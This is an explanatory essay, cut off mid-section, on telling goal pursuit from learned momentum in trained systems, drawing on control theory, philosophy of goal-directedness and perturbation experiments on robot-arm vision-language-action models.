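# How to tell goal pursuit from momentum in learned systems

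## What is the difference between pursuing an outcome and continuing a trajectory?

Goal pursuit and momentum are two explanations of how a trained system, such as a robot arm, a game-playing program or a language model, reaches a particular outcome. A system that pursues an outcome compares the current state with that outcome and acts to reduce the difference. A system that runs on momentum continues a sequence or response learned in training, and reaches the outcome as long as circumstances stay close to those of training. A single successful run can look the same in both cases, so researchers disturb the system and watch what it does next, using ideas from control engineering, the psychology of animal learning and machine learning.

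Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the system. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online introduction to the field, writes the policy as a function of the state, but adds that in practice the system usually has only its observations to go on. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. For agents built on language models, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy more broadly, as a map from the whole history of observations, actions and rewards to a probability for each possible next action, so the agent's own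 earlier output helps determine what it does next.

Control engineers distinguish open-loop control, in which a system carries out a sequence of actions fixed in advance, from closed-loop control, in which it chooses each action from observations of the results so far. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a textbook on feedback, explains that a controller that measures the difference between the actual and desired values of a quantity can correct for it, even when the properties of the machinery change. An open-loop controller can't make this correction. In a predictable world it doesn't need to, because the starting state and the list of actions determine the states that follow, as *Open-loop control laws*, a section of a textbook on planning, points out. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents algorithms that learn one fixed sequence of actions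 instead of a policy that reacts to states.

Most trained policies receive observations at every step, so they are closed loops by design. It takes an experiment to find out whether those observations affect what the system does.

Goal pursuit is closed-loop control in which the observed gap between the present state and a particular outcome determines the action. Momentum is the continuation of a learned sequence or response whether or not it still leads to the outcome. The word is a figure of speech with no agreed technical sense in this contrast, and neighbouring fields use it in several other senses. In behavioural momentum theory, which *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* applies to relapse after treatment, the momentum of a response is its rate of reinforcement (the "mass") times its baseline rate (the "velocity"). *Building momentum* defines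 it as progress toward a goal times the current rate of reward, a product that keeps people working at the goal, which is close to the opposite of aimless continuation. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), momentum is a term in an update rule that makes an agent's simulated mood slow to change direction. The closest concept is probably "conversational inertia", which *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes as language-model agents imitating their own previous responses as if these were examples to follow.

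If momentum is defined as the opposite of goal pursuit, it has to include both replaying a fixed sequence and giving a response tied to a cue. These behave differently when disturbed, as a toy example shows.

### Three controllers on a track

A robot stands at cell 0 of a track whose cells run from 0 to 20. There is a charger at cell 10, and also a marker painted on the floor of cell 10. Three controllers could drive the robot:

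- The replayer takes ten steps right and stops. It consults nothing but its own count of steps.
- The marker-follower checks the floor before each step. If it is standing on the marker it stops, and otherwise it steps right.
- The charger-seeker compares its position with the charger's and steps toward the charger, left or right, until the two coincide.

Without interference, all three pass through the same cells in the same order and stop at cell 10, so watching more undisturbed runs would not help tell them apart.

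Suppose an experimenter pushes the robot back three cells after its fifth step, from cell 5 to cell 2. The replayer has five steps left and stops at 7. The marker-follower and the charger-seeker carry on to 10. If the experimenter instead pushes the robot forward six cells after its seventh step, it lands on cell 13, beyond the marker and the charger. The replayer takes its last three steps and stops at 16. The marker-follower keeps stepping right, looking for a marker that is now behind it, until the track ends at 20. Only the charger-seeker turns round. In a last test, the experimenter moves the charger to cell 4 before the start and leaves the marker where it was.

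| What the experimenter does | Replayer stops at | Marker-follower stops at | Charger-seeker stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pushes the robot back three cells after step 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Pushes the robot forward six cells after step 7 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| Moves the charger alone to cell 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

A system can use feedback without pursuing an outcome. A sensor reading decides each step the marker-follower takes, but the reading carries no information about the charger, or even about which way the marker lies. The marker-follower is therefore closed-loop but still runs on momentum, much like what psychologists call a habit, a response that a cue sets off whatever its outcome is now worth. Someone who tried only the backward push would see the marker-follower recover and might mistakenly conclude that it was pursuing the charger.

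A test separates only explanations that predict different responses to it. The backward push distinguishes only the replayer from the other two controllers, and moving the charger distinguishes only the charger-seeker. The forward push distinguishes all three, but it would not distinguish the charger-seeker from a fourth controller that steps toward cell 10 from either side, wherever the charger is. This controller stops at 10 in every row of the table, and only moving the charger tells it apart from the charger-seeker. It also pursues an outcome, but the outcome is reaching cell 10 rather than reaching the charger. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the same difficulty in general terms, arguing that it is hard to distinguish a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a more finely specified one, whether by testing behaviour or by examining a model's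 internals.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the rule a mathematical form. Let M(π) be the score of a policy π, and let φ(π) be the property of interest, for instance its strategy. If two policies have M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test B, which an experimenter computes from trajectories, has to satisfy

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B).

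On the track, M could be whether the undisturbed robot ends on the charger, and B could be the list of four stopping cells, which is (10, 7, 16, 10) for the replayer, (10, 10, 20, 10) for the marker-follower and (10, 10, 10, 4) for the charger-seeker. Read strictly, the condition has to hold for every pair of policies that differ in the property, but an experimenter can usually check only the rival policies that somebody has thought of.

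In psychology experiments by Seligman and Maier, dogs that could not stop a series of shocks later stayed passive even when they could escape. One explanation was that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Another was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and animals with control learn to suppress it. Decades of experiments could not separate these explanations because, as *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recounts, both predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Amat and colleagues tested the two explanations by silencing a region of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats ended their shocks by turning a wheel. If helplessness is learned, these rats should have coped well afterwards, because they had control. If control works by suppressing passivity through that region,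 they should have become passive. A day later, in a new escape task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

### What a perturbation can change

A perturbation is a change that an experimenter makes to a system's state, actions, surroundings or internals to see how it responds. To tell goal pursuit from momentum, it helps to separate changes to the path, the outcome and the internals. The two pushes change the path, because they put the robot somewhere its own steps would not have taken it and leave the charger where it was. Moving the charger changes the outcome. Cutting the charger's power would also change the outcome, because the charger would stay in place but no longer work.

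The experimenter can also change values inside the controller. If the charger-seeker keeps the charger's position in memory, overwriting the stored 10 with a 4 will make the robot stop at cell 4, even though no charger is there. Adding three to the replayer's step count after its fifth step makes it stop at cell 7, exactly where the backward push leaves it. The experimenter therefore can't tell from the stopping cell alone which kind of disturbance took place.

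Experiments on real networks have the same structure. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models almost always closed it where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

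This result has at least two possible explanations. The familiar scene may trigger a familiar movement, or the words of the instruction may retrieve a familiar place. Both predict the same spot, because the object's training place was also the scene's usual destination. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. A policy that follows the scene should then go to the old task's location, one that retrieves a place from the words should go where the newly requested object stood in training, and one that locates the object by sight should go to the object. Three models went to the old task's location. The other three, including π0.5 in most episodes, went to the newly requested object's training place. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a similar pair of tests on a policy that puts a named fruit on a plate.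 When the instruction named another fruit, the policy still reached for the original one in 10 of 10 episodes. When the target and another object swapped places, it grasped the target in 3 of 18, though a fumbled grasp of the right fruit also counted as a miss.

π0.5 sometimes found the moved object but usually did not, and its behaviour alone could not show why. The model might not use the image, or it might use the image but have something else override it. Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes inside the network, one at a time. By a stricter count, the intact model reached the object in 29 of 200 episodes. That number fell to 0 when they blocked the route by which the instruction acts through the image, and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route from instruction to action. The network apparently contains both a pull toward the object and a pull toward its old place, and the second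 is usually stronger. In the original scenes, where both pulls lead to the same spot, the model with its direct route blocked still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. Goal pursuit and momentum can therefore coexist in one system, so it is slightly misleading to ask which of the two a system shows.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded π0.5's activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input) during one task and injected them while the model was processing images of another task's scene. The arm reproduced the recorded task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a physical arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm from its position during recording, and the gripper still closed at the recorded position in all 50 runs, on the wrong block or on empty air. This is strong evidence that the injected activations can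 override the camera, but weaker evidence about what the arm does without injection.

Failure under perturbation does not by itself show momentum. If the charger-seeker has a broken reverse gear, a push to cell 13 leaves it stuck there, even if it registers the gap accurately. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats limited ability as a confounder for this reason, and gives its agent standard capability tests before changing the environment. Success under perturbation can also mislead. Cherep and colleagues describe a comparison by Raffin and colleagues in which a simple open-loop oscillator scored competitively with learned walking controllers. Under sensor noise, the learned controllers got sharply worse, while the oscillator kept working because it does not depend on the sensors.

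### Why the difference matters for prediction

Training selects policies that reach the outcome under training conditions, but a policy can do that without using the outcome to choose its actions. The difference shows up when conditions change. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on arguments about AI risk, describes two flawless players of noughts and crosses. One searches the possible moves for the best one under the rules, and the other looks up its moves in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching player still plays optimally, but the table player now loses to almost anybody. According to the essay, attributing a goal to a system is useful because it lets us predict that the system will do whatever best achieves the goal in new circumstances. This requires some limit on what counts as a goal, since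 "make the moves in this table" would otherwise qualify, and the essay acknowledges that it has no theory of where the limit lies.

Choosing the wrong explanation for a robot arm's behaviour leads to badly wrong predictions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language-action models that succeed more than 90% of the time on a standard benchmark, whose test scenes barely differ from the training scenes. Anyone who took the 90% as evidence of goal pursuit would have expected moving the objects to make little difference, but success nearly collapsed. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm grasped at the air where the bottle had been, and replacing the instruction with nonsense barely changed its movement. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely on rote memorisation. That may be too strong for π0.5, which kept a success rate of 0.38 on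 one group of tasks after the objects moved. Zhang and colleagues later found that this model's use of the image was more often overridden than absent. They amplified the image route and suppressed the direct route, with no further training, and the rate at which the model reached moved objects rose from 22.0% to 52.6%.

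## What must a course-correcting system show, according to control theory?

A course-correcting system has to change its actions when something disturbs the result, by enough to cancel most of the disturbance. How much it should cancel depends on the strength of the feedback. We can work out this amount using the example of a heated room.

### A heater with a thermostat

Let p be the temperature of a room, d the temperature outside, and o the number of degrees the heater adds, so that p = o + d. The thermostat has a set value r, and the heater's contribution is proportional to the gap between r and p:

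o = G(r − p).

G is the gain, the number of degrees the heater adds for each degree of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives p = G(r − p) + d, and solving for p gives

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

With r = 20, G = 99 and d = 0, the room settles at 19.8. If the temperature outside falls to −10, the heater's contribution rises from 19.8 to 29.7, which makes up 9.9 of the 10 lost degrees, and the room settles at 19.7. A heater fixed at o = 20 holds the room at exactly 20 when d = 0, but the room falls to 10 when the temperature outside is −10.

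In general, a change Δd outside moves the room by Δd/(1 + G), where without opposition it would move the room by the full Δd. The share of the disturbance that the system cancels is therefore

S = 1 − (observed change)/(change without opposition) = G/(1 + G).

| Gain G | Room when d = 0 | Room when d = −10 | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 18 | 17 | 90% |
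| 99 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 99% |

S is useful because an experimenter can compute it without opening the thermostat, using only the change that happened and the change that would have happened without opposition. The gain is then G = S/(1 − S). A negative S means the system's response made the disturbance worse.

*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) derives the same result for living things, with G as the product of all the gains around the loop. Flach's *Control with an Eye for Perception* derives it for people operating machines. In both versions, when the set value changes, the controlled quantity also changes by G/(1 + G) times as much. Turning the dial from 20 down to 10 cools the room with G = 99 by 9.9 degrees. When feedback is strong, the room's temperature follows the dial almost fully and barely changes with the weather.

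### The test for the controlled variable

A thermostat has a dial that anyone can read. An animal or a trained network doesn't, so the experimenter has to guess which quantity it is controlling and then check the guess. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, devised a test for this. The theory holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internal set values. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, argues that an organism's behaviour is not its motor output but some consequence of that output combined with unpredictable disturbances. The thing to look for is a consequence that stays steady while the output varies. The test goes as follows:

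1. Propose a variable that the system might be controlling, such as the temperature of the room.
2. Disturb that variable by a route other than the system's own actions, for instance by opening a window.
3. Predict how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
4. Compare the prediction with what happens. If the variable moves as far as predicted, reject the proposal. If it moves much less, something is opposing the disturbance.
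5. Check that the system can sense the variable and that its actions can affect it. Blocking the sensor should end the opposition.

Powers and colleagues point out that an effect of the manipulation counts against the hypothesis here, whereas in most experiments researchers hope for one. They give the example of beavers, which might build dams partly to quieten running water. When researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, the beavers piled mud on it. Powers and colleagues take this as evidence that beavers control the loudness of the sound, but it also fits a habit in which the sound triggers mud-piling whether or not the mud quietens it. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether the beavers change what they do when the mud fails to quieten the loudspeaker.

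The last step often forces a revision of the first. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, imagines a candle next to a thermostat. The candle warms the sensor, so the furnace cuts its output and the rest of the room gets colder. This shows that the thermostat controls the temperature of its own sensor. "The temperature of the room" was a slightly wrong description, though on most days nobody would notice the difference.

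Powers and colleagues describe a computer demonstration of how the test picks one variable out of several. Three nearly unrelated disturbances make a ball on the screen drift sideways, change shape and rock up and down. The participant has one slider, which affects all three aspects equally, and privately chooses one aspect to hold steady for a minute. The program then identifies the chosen aspect, and is almost never wrong. The slider correlates best with the two aspects that the participant is ignoring, because it moves them without cancelling their disturbances. If the participant cancels disturbance d₁ perfectly, the slider's position is −d₁ and the chosen aspect stays at zero. An ignored aspect, with its own disturbance d₂, moves as d₂ − d₁. If the disturbances are independent and equally large, that aspect has a correlation of about 0.71 with the slider, and its standard deviation is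 about 41% larger than it would be if nobody touched the slider.

### Three models of one person

In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) used disturbances to compare three explanations of the same behaviour. One person moved a handle to keep a cursor level with a target on a screen. In the first phase, the target moved up and down at a steady speed. In the second, its speed changed at random, and in the third, a hidden random disturbance also moved the cursor. They recorded one minute of data in each phase.

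The researchers fitted three models to the first phase and then left them unchanged. The replayed plan, which they call the "cognitive" model, repeats the handle movements that suited the steady target. The stimulus-response rule sets the handle at 0.89 times the target's position, minus 0.8. The feedback model keeps moving the handle for as long as the gap between cursor and target differs from a set value. For the second and third phases, the researchers generated the models' predictions before the person's run, and the person had no practice. The table gives the correlation between each model's handle movements and the person's.

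| Model | Steady target | Target with random speeds | Random speeds and a hidden disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed plan | .977 | .230 | .119 |
| Stimulus-response rule | .977 | .989 | .296 |
| Feedback | .989 | .981 | .996 |

In the first phase the three models are practically indistinguishable, like the three robots on the track. The random speeds in the second phase rule out the replayed plan. The stimulus-response rule is not ruled out until the third phase, because before then a handle that follows the target also puts the cursor in the right place.

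The reported results come from one person, and supporters of the feedback model built the models it was compared with. A planner that kept revising its plan would have done better than the replayed one. Bourbon and Powers reply that a planner that compares its plan with what it perceives and acts to remove the difference is a control system. That seems right, but it means the experiment is evidence only against fixed plans, not against planning in general.

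Richard Marken, another leading researcher in perceptual control theory, worked with Powers on an experiment in which the feedback model also failed. Powers describes it in a message printed with Bourbon and Powers's article. Partway through a tracking task, the computer reversed the connection between handle and cursor without a jolt that would have revealed the change. Each correction then increased the error, which led to a larger correction. For about 0.4 seconds, the error grew exponentially for both the person and the model, in much the same way. The person then regained control, but the model did not. Marken and Powers added a second level to the model that reversed the direction of its corrections when it detected this runaway error, and the model then predicted the behaviour again.

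If the person had been replaying a hand movement, the path would have been a mirror image of the usual one, with no exponential runaway. The runaway during the 0.4 seconds in which the person did worst is therefore good evidence that feedback was driving the hand.

### The statistical signature

Runkel's *Do it yourself* (2003) describes a demonstration with two rubber bands knotted together. One person pulls one end, and the other person tries to keep the knot over a dot. Every movement of the first hand produces an opposite movement of the second, while the knot hardly moves.

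Feedback produces the same pattern in data. Kennaway simulated a controller for 1,000 seconds against a smoothly varying random disturbance. The controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, while the controlled variable's correlations with the disturbance (0.043) and the output (0.002) were indistinguishable from zero in this set-up. Bourbon and Powers's participant produced almost the same figures in the third phase, with correlations of −0.992 between handle and disturbance and 0.101 between cursor and disturbance.

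This can badly mislead an observer who looks only at correlations. The disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable, but the controlled variable seems unrelated to both, so the observer might easily conclude that the controller senses the disturbance directly. Powers and colleagues call a related mistake the "behavioral illusion". When the gain is high, the size of the response depends almost entirely on the environment. In the heated room, a ten-degree drop outside produces 9.9 degrees of extra heating if G is 99 and 9.99 if G is 999. The response therefore looks like a fixed reaction to the weather and carries very little information about the mechanism behind it.

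The near-zero correlation also doesn't hold for every controller. In the heater example, p is a straight-line function of d, so without noise the two have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the room's temperature changes only a hundredth as much as the weather's. Kennaway's controller produces a near-zero correlation because it integrates, meaning it keeps changing its output as long as any error remains. Its remaining error follows the disturbance's rate of change, and a fluctuating quantity has roughly no correlation with its own rate of change. The share cancelled is the safer measure because it compares the sizes of movements and works for both controllers.

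### Criticism of perceptual control theory

Wilson (2016), in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*, accepts that behaviour is closed-loop control but objects that the theory doesn't explain what information a task offers to the senses. Without that explanation, Wilson argues, researchers can pick whatever variable makes their model fit. His main example is Marken's model of people moving both hands rhythmically. People who alternate their hands faster and faster tend to slip into moving them symmetrically. Marken's model doesn't reproduce this switch, and Wilson thinks this is because it controls variables that people don't control.

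Marken replied in the comments that the model's equations constrain it severely, that each component corresponds to something in the nervous system or the environment, and that a theory should be judged by how well it fits the data. He also challenged Wilson to show a rival model that produced the coordinated movements in the experiment at all. But by Marken's own standard, the missing switch counts against his model. The dispute doesn't undermine the logic of the test, but it does show a weakness in the first step, proposing a variable, because the test can only reject a variable that someone has already proposed. A person studying a neural network has less intuition to draw on for that step than a person studying hands.

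A different objection in *Closed Loop* (Blom, Powers and colleagues, 1993) is that control that holds something steady is a poor description of top performance. A high jumper wants as much height as possible, and for a rocket travelling to Mars at full power throughout, the only decision is when to turn round. This matters for the test because a system that maximises a quantity may have no set value that a disturbance could push it away from.

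### What can mislead the test

A disturbance may be too strong for the system to cancel. Suppose the heater can add at most 25 degrees. When the temperature outside drops from 0 to −5, the heater still cancels 99% of the change. At −10 it would need to add 29.7 degrees, so the room falls to 15 and the share cancelled drops to 52%. The thermostat still detects the gap, but the heater is already at its maximum. Kennaway advises keeping disturbances within the size and speed that the system can handle.

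Delay causes larger errors. The equation for p describes a room that has settled, so an experimenter who takes a reading immediately after the cold arrives will see the whole ten-degree drop. A delay can also turn a correction into a new disturbance. If the heater with G = 99 sets its output once a minute from the previous minute's temperature, and the cold takes the room to 9.8, the heater responds to the error of 10.2 with 1,009.8 degrees of heating, and the calculated room temperature rises to 999.8. Flach explains that, in general, when a signal lags by half a cycle, each correction enlarges the error, so the gain at that frequency has to be below 1. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes a trade-off in which a system with a higher loop gain has to respond more slowly. Wild oscillation after a push may therefore come from feedback that is too strong for its delay.

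Fast disturbances can hide feedback. Kennaway repeated the simulations with controllers that took about a second to settle and disturbances that changed within a tenth of a second. The usual signature of feedback disappeared, and in some versions the controller's output did not correlate with any other variable.

Low gain makes the result ambiguous. With G = 0.1, the system cancels 9% of a disturbance, which measurement noise could easily hide. A wrong prediction in the third step can make a system appear to correct a disturbance when it does not. If thick walls let only one degree of a ten-degree drop into the room, an experimenter who expected all ten will credit the heater with cancelling 90%, even if it is switched off. Things that come to rest passively, like a ball in a bowl, can also be mistaken for course-correcting systems. The best protection against a wrong prediction is to measure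 the unopposed effect. For a trained policy, one could record its actions in an undisturbed run and replay them under the disturbance.

Feedforward is the hardest case, because it can pass most of the test without any feedback. A feedforward controller senses a disturbance before it has an effect and compensates in advance. For example, a heater could have a thermometer outside the house, none inside, and the rule o = 20 − d. The room then stays at exactly 20 in any weather, so S is 100%, better than the thermostat with G = 99. If an open window then cools the room by another five degrees on the cold day, the feedforward heater cannot detect this, and the room falls to 15. With the thermostat, the room falls from 19.7 to 19.65.

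Kennaway adds that feedforward needs an accurate model of how the disturbance and the output affect the result, and any inaccuracy goes uncorrected. Organisms probably combine feedforward and feedback. Powers and colleagues suggest that an animal can learn to shiver when cold air reaches its skin, before its core temperature drops. To tell feedforward from feedback, an experimenter should use disturbances that the system can detect only through the controlled variable, like the hidden one in Bourbon and Powers's third phase.

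### The internal model principle

A successful feedforward controller needs a model of its surroundings. The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s, says that a sufficiently good feedback controller has one too. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states it informally: a good controller "incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals" it has to track. The formal version makes two assertions:

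- Error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model.
- Perfect regulation that survives changes in the system's parameters implies both error feedback and an internal model.

The "model" can be very small. The thermostat with G = 99 never quite reaches 20, because it produces heat only while some error remains. An integrating heater does reach 20 for any constant outside temperature, because it can hold its output steady when the error is zero. Its whole model is this ability to produce a constant output, which matches the constant temperature outside. If the outside temperature falls steadily, the integrating heater lags by a fixed amount, and removing the lag takes a second integrator, which can reproduce a steady fall.

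Wonham's proof of the first assertion assumes that the whole system settles from any starting state and that the error is exactly zero once it has settled. It also assumes error feedback, meaning that outside events influence the controller only while there is an error, and that the outside signal is detectable through the controller. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay, interprets this last condition as a rule for labelling states, under which two outside states count as different only if they eventually make a difference to the controller. The second assertion requires all these conditions except error feedback to hold across a rich range of parameter values, and error feedback then follows.

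Under the assumption about error feedback, a controller runs open loop while it is on target, generating its actions from its own internal state, and closes the loop only after something pushes it off. An undisturbed run would therefore show only momentum, even in a system that is fully able to correct itself. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider this a strong assumption in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. It fails, for example, when a noisy system has to stay within a margin around its target, because the controller then has to keep reacting.

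Few learned systems meet these conditions, because their regulation is imperfect, their surroundings are noisy, and training rarely guarantees recovery from every starting state. Wonham leaves adaptation and learning as open questions. Baltieri and colleagues stress that even where the theorem applies, its "model" is a mapping an outside analyst draws between the system and the controller, and need not correspond to a separate mechanism inside. Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition is so permissive that it covers systems with no internal model in the ordinary sense. For Thobani, a real model must make predictions that represent variables in the world and that the agent can use.

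*General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel, proves a separate result that does concern learned agents. An agent that can generalise across goals that take several steps to reach must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and one can extract this model from the agent's policy. The proof assumes competence across many goals, which a system trained to reach one outcome may not have.

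The converse of each result is false, because a system can contain an excellent model of its surroundings and still not correct its course. Bourbon and Powers's replayed plan contained a perfect copy of the target's movement in the first phase, but it was the first of the three models to fail.

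## Is every system that returns to the same end state pursuing it?

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when pushed aside, but hardly anyone would say it is trying to get there. Feedback systems also return after a push, so a definition of goal pursuit based only on the return includes the marble unless another criterion is added to exclude it. Philosophers argued for decades over what that criterion should be without agreeing on one. AI researchers have since proposed definitions with further requirements, for instance that a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

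### Definitions based on return

The modern debate began with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. Whether this excludes the marble, which seems to receive no signals from the bottom of the bowl, depends on what counts as a signal. Near the bottom of a round bowl of radius R, gravity pushes a marble of mass m back with a force of about −mgx/R, where x is its displacement and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A heater with a thermostat follows the same kind of equation, because its response is proportional to the gap between the actual and set temperatures and acts against it.

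The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by behaviour, so that one account would cover people, other organisms and machines. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out Nagel's two criteria. Behaviour is plastic with respect to an end state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever would otherwise keep it from that state. The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on the current concentration.

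Alex Flint similarly defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, to a smaller target set, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with x − 0.2x(x² − 2). From 1, the guesses go to 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and on towards 1.414. If somebody overwrites the guess with 1.8 during the run, the next guesses are 1.354 and 1.399, and the final answer is unchanged. But 3 and 4 are outside the basin. Overwriting the guess with 3 makes the program settle on minus the square root of two, and overwriting it with 4 makes the guesses diverge.

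Mathematicians call a target set of this kind an attractor. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. A system far from equilibrium needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to stay as it is. The paper uses this definition to explain plasticity, persistence and negative feedback without appealing to conscious intention or to causes in the future.

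### The marble in the bowl

The marble is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it returns after a push. It also has a basin and a target set. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, and examines six extra conditions that Nagel or his defenders proposed, or might propose, to exclude marbles and pendulums. Sommerhoff's requirement of "orthogonality", that certain variables must be able to vary independently of each other, inspired several of these conditions.

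| Extra condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature meets it |
| At least two independent forces restore the end state | A steel pendulum hanging above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces are coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail it, because each responds only to the blood |
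| The restoring forces are independent of the deflecting forces | Most goal-directed systems fail it, because they make the two balance |
| They are independent except for the balance that the system itself creates | The marble meets it, because smashing the bowl destroys the balance |
| The link between deflecting and restoring forces is not simple and direct | A pendulum with enough pointless machinery attached meets it |

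Bedau argues that the marble isn't pursuing a goal because its return benefits nobody. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside its head as an organ of balance, the same motion would serve a goal, because it would benefit the animal. This account fits our intuitions about organs fairly well, but it is much less useful for telling goal pursuit from momentum. Bedau accepts that the benefit doesn't change the marble's dynamics, so pushing the marble couldn't reveal whether it was part of such an organ.

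Heylighen's definition appears to exclude the marble, since a marble at rest needs no energy to stay at the bottom, but it admits other systems. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that return to an attractor is too permissive a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They care about where a system's norms come from. A cell produces and repairs the structures that keep it going, whereas a user decides what a thermostat is for. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, similarly treat goals as temporary attractors that serve an organism's maintenance of itself. These are reasonable accounts of what is special about life, but we can't use the origin of a robot arm's norms to tell whether the arm will follow an object that has moved.

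Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, but a weak one. A barrier halfway down the slope stops the ball for good, whereas a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. On this view, optimizing systems vary continuously in robustness, and only some of them are goal-directed agents. Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system because it regrows after losing a branch, but not as a goal-directed agent.

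Flint also considers whether a very small change can give a system a different target without making it less robust. Turning a thermostat's dial does this, but giving the marble a new resting place requires reshaping or tilting the bowl. I think this is the best of the simple distinctions, provided the system stays robust after the change. That condition is needed because changing the replayer's stored count from ten steps to four would also give it a new stopping place, but it still would not recover from a push.

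Even a system with very little internal structure can recover in a way that looks purposeful. In Lenia, a computer simulation, every cell of a grid repeatedly updates its value from its neighbours' values by the same rule. Some patterns travel across the grid while keeping their shape. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) placed four such patterns in ten environments containing regions that supplied no information to the rule. They started each pattern in 360 different directions and ran it for 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from these regions, although nobody had designed them to, while the fourth usually died on contact.

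Cool and colleagues treat each pattern as an attractor and suggest that it gives up its heading to preserve its form. There is good evidence that it preserves its form, which recovers when the heading often doesn't. However, large turns occurred only during long, distorted recoveries, and a disturbance on the right flank generally produced a turn to the left. The turn may therefore be a side effect of the pattern re-forming, with nothing in the system comparing headings. The pattern would return to the attractor under either explanation.

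### The bottle cap

Under another definition, a system optimises for an outcome if the outcome is much better than it would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. Daniel Filan's counterexample is a bottle cap. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so the definition counts the cap as optimising for water in the bottle, even though it is only a rigid object of a convenient shape. Filan also gives the example of a liver, which doesn't optimise for income even though a person without one would earn very little.

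Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the water merely stays within the set of configurations where it began. It doesn't move from a larger basin to a smaller target, and a water molecule placed outside the bottle doesn't come back. But the definition would also exclude a machine that skilfully protects a chess position from interference and stops acting once a piece has moved. That machine seems to pursue an outcome, even though its basin and target are identical. One could answer that interference begins before any piece moves, so we should examine how the machine responds to an approaching hand.

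The comparison with absence can also miss goal pursuit that is there. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a thought experiment that philosophers use to argue that a person can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose an attendant would carry the charger-seeker to the charger if its controller failed. Removing the controller would then not change where the robot ends up, even though the robot steers toward the charger when the controller works. Similarly, if an experimenter disables part of a network and the outcome stays the same, that part may still have been steering toward the outcome, because another part may have taken over.

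### Aiming at something that does not exist

A salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. Okasha (2022) uses this case in *Goal Attributions in Biology* against definitions of goal pursuit that rest on feedback alone. Rosenblueth and colleagues require signals from the goal, but a missing stream sends none. The salmon's arrival can't be an attractor either, because that state no longer exists for the salmon to approach.

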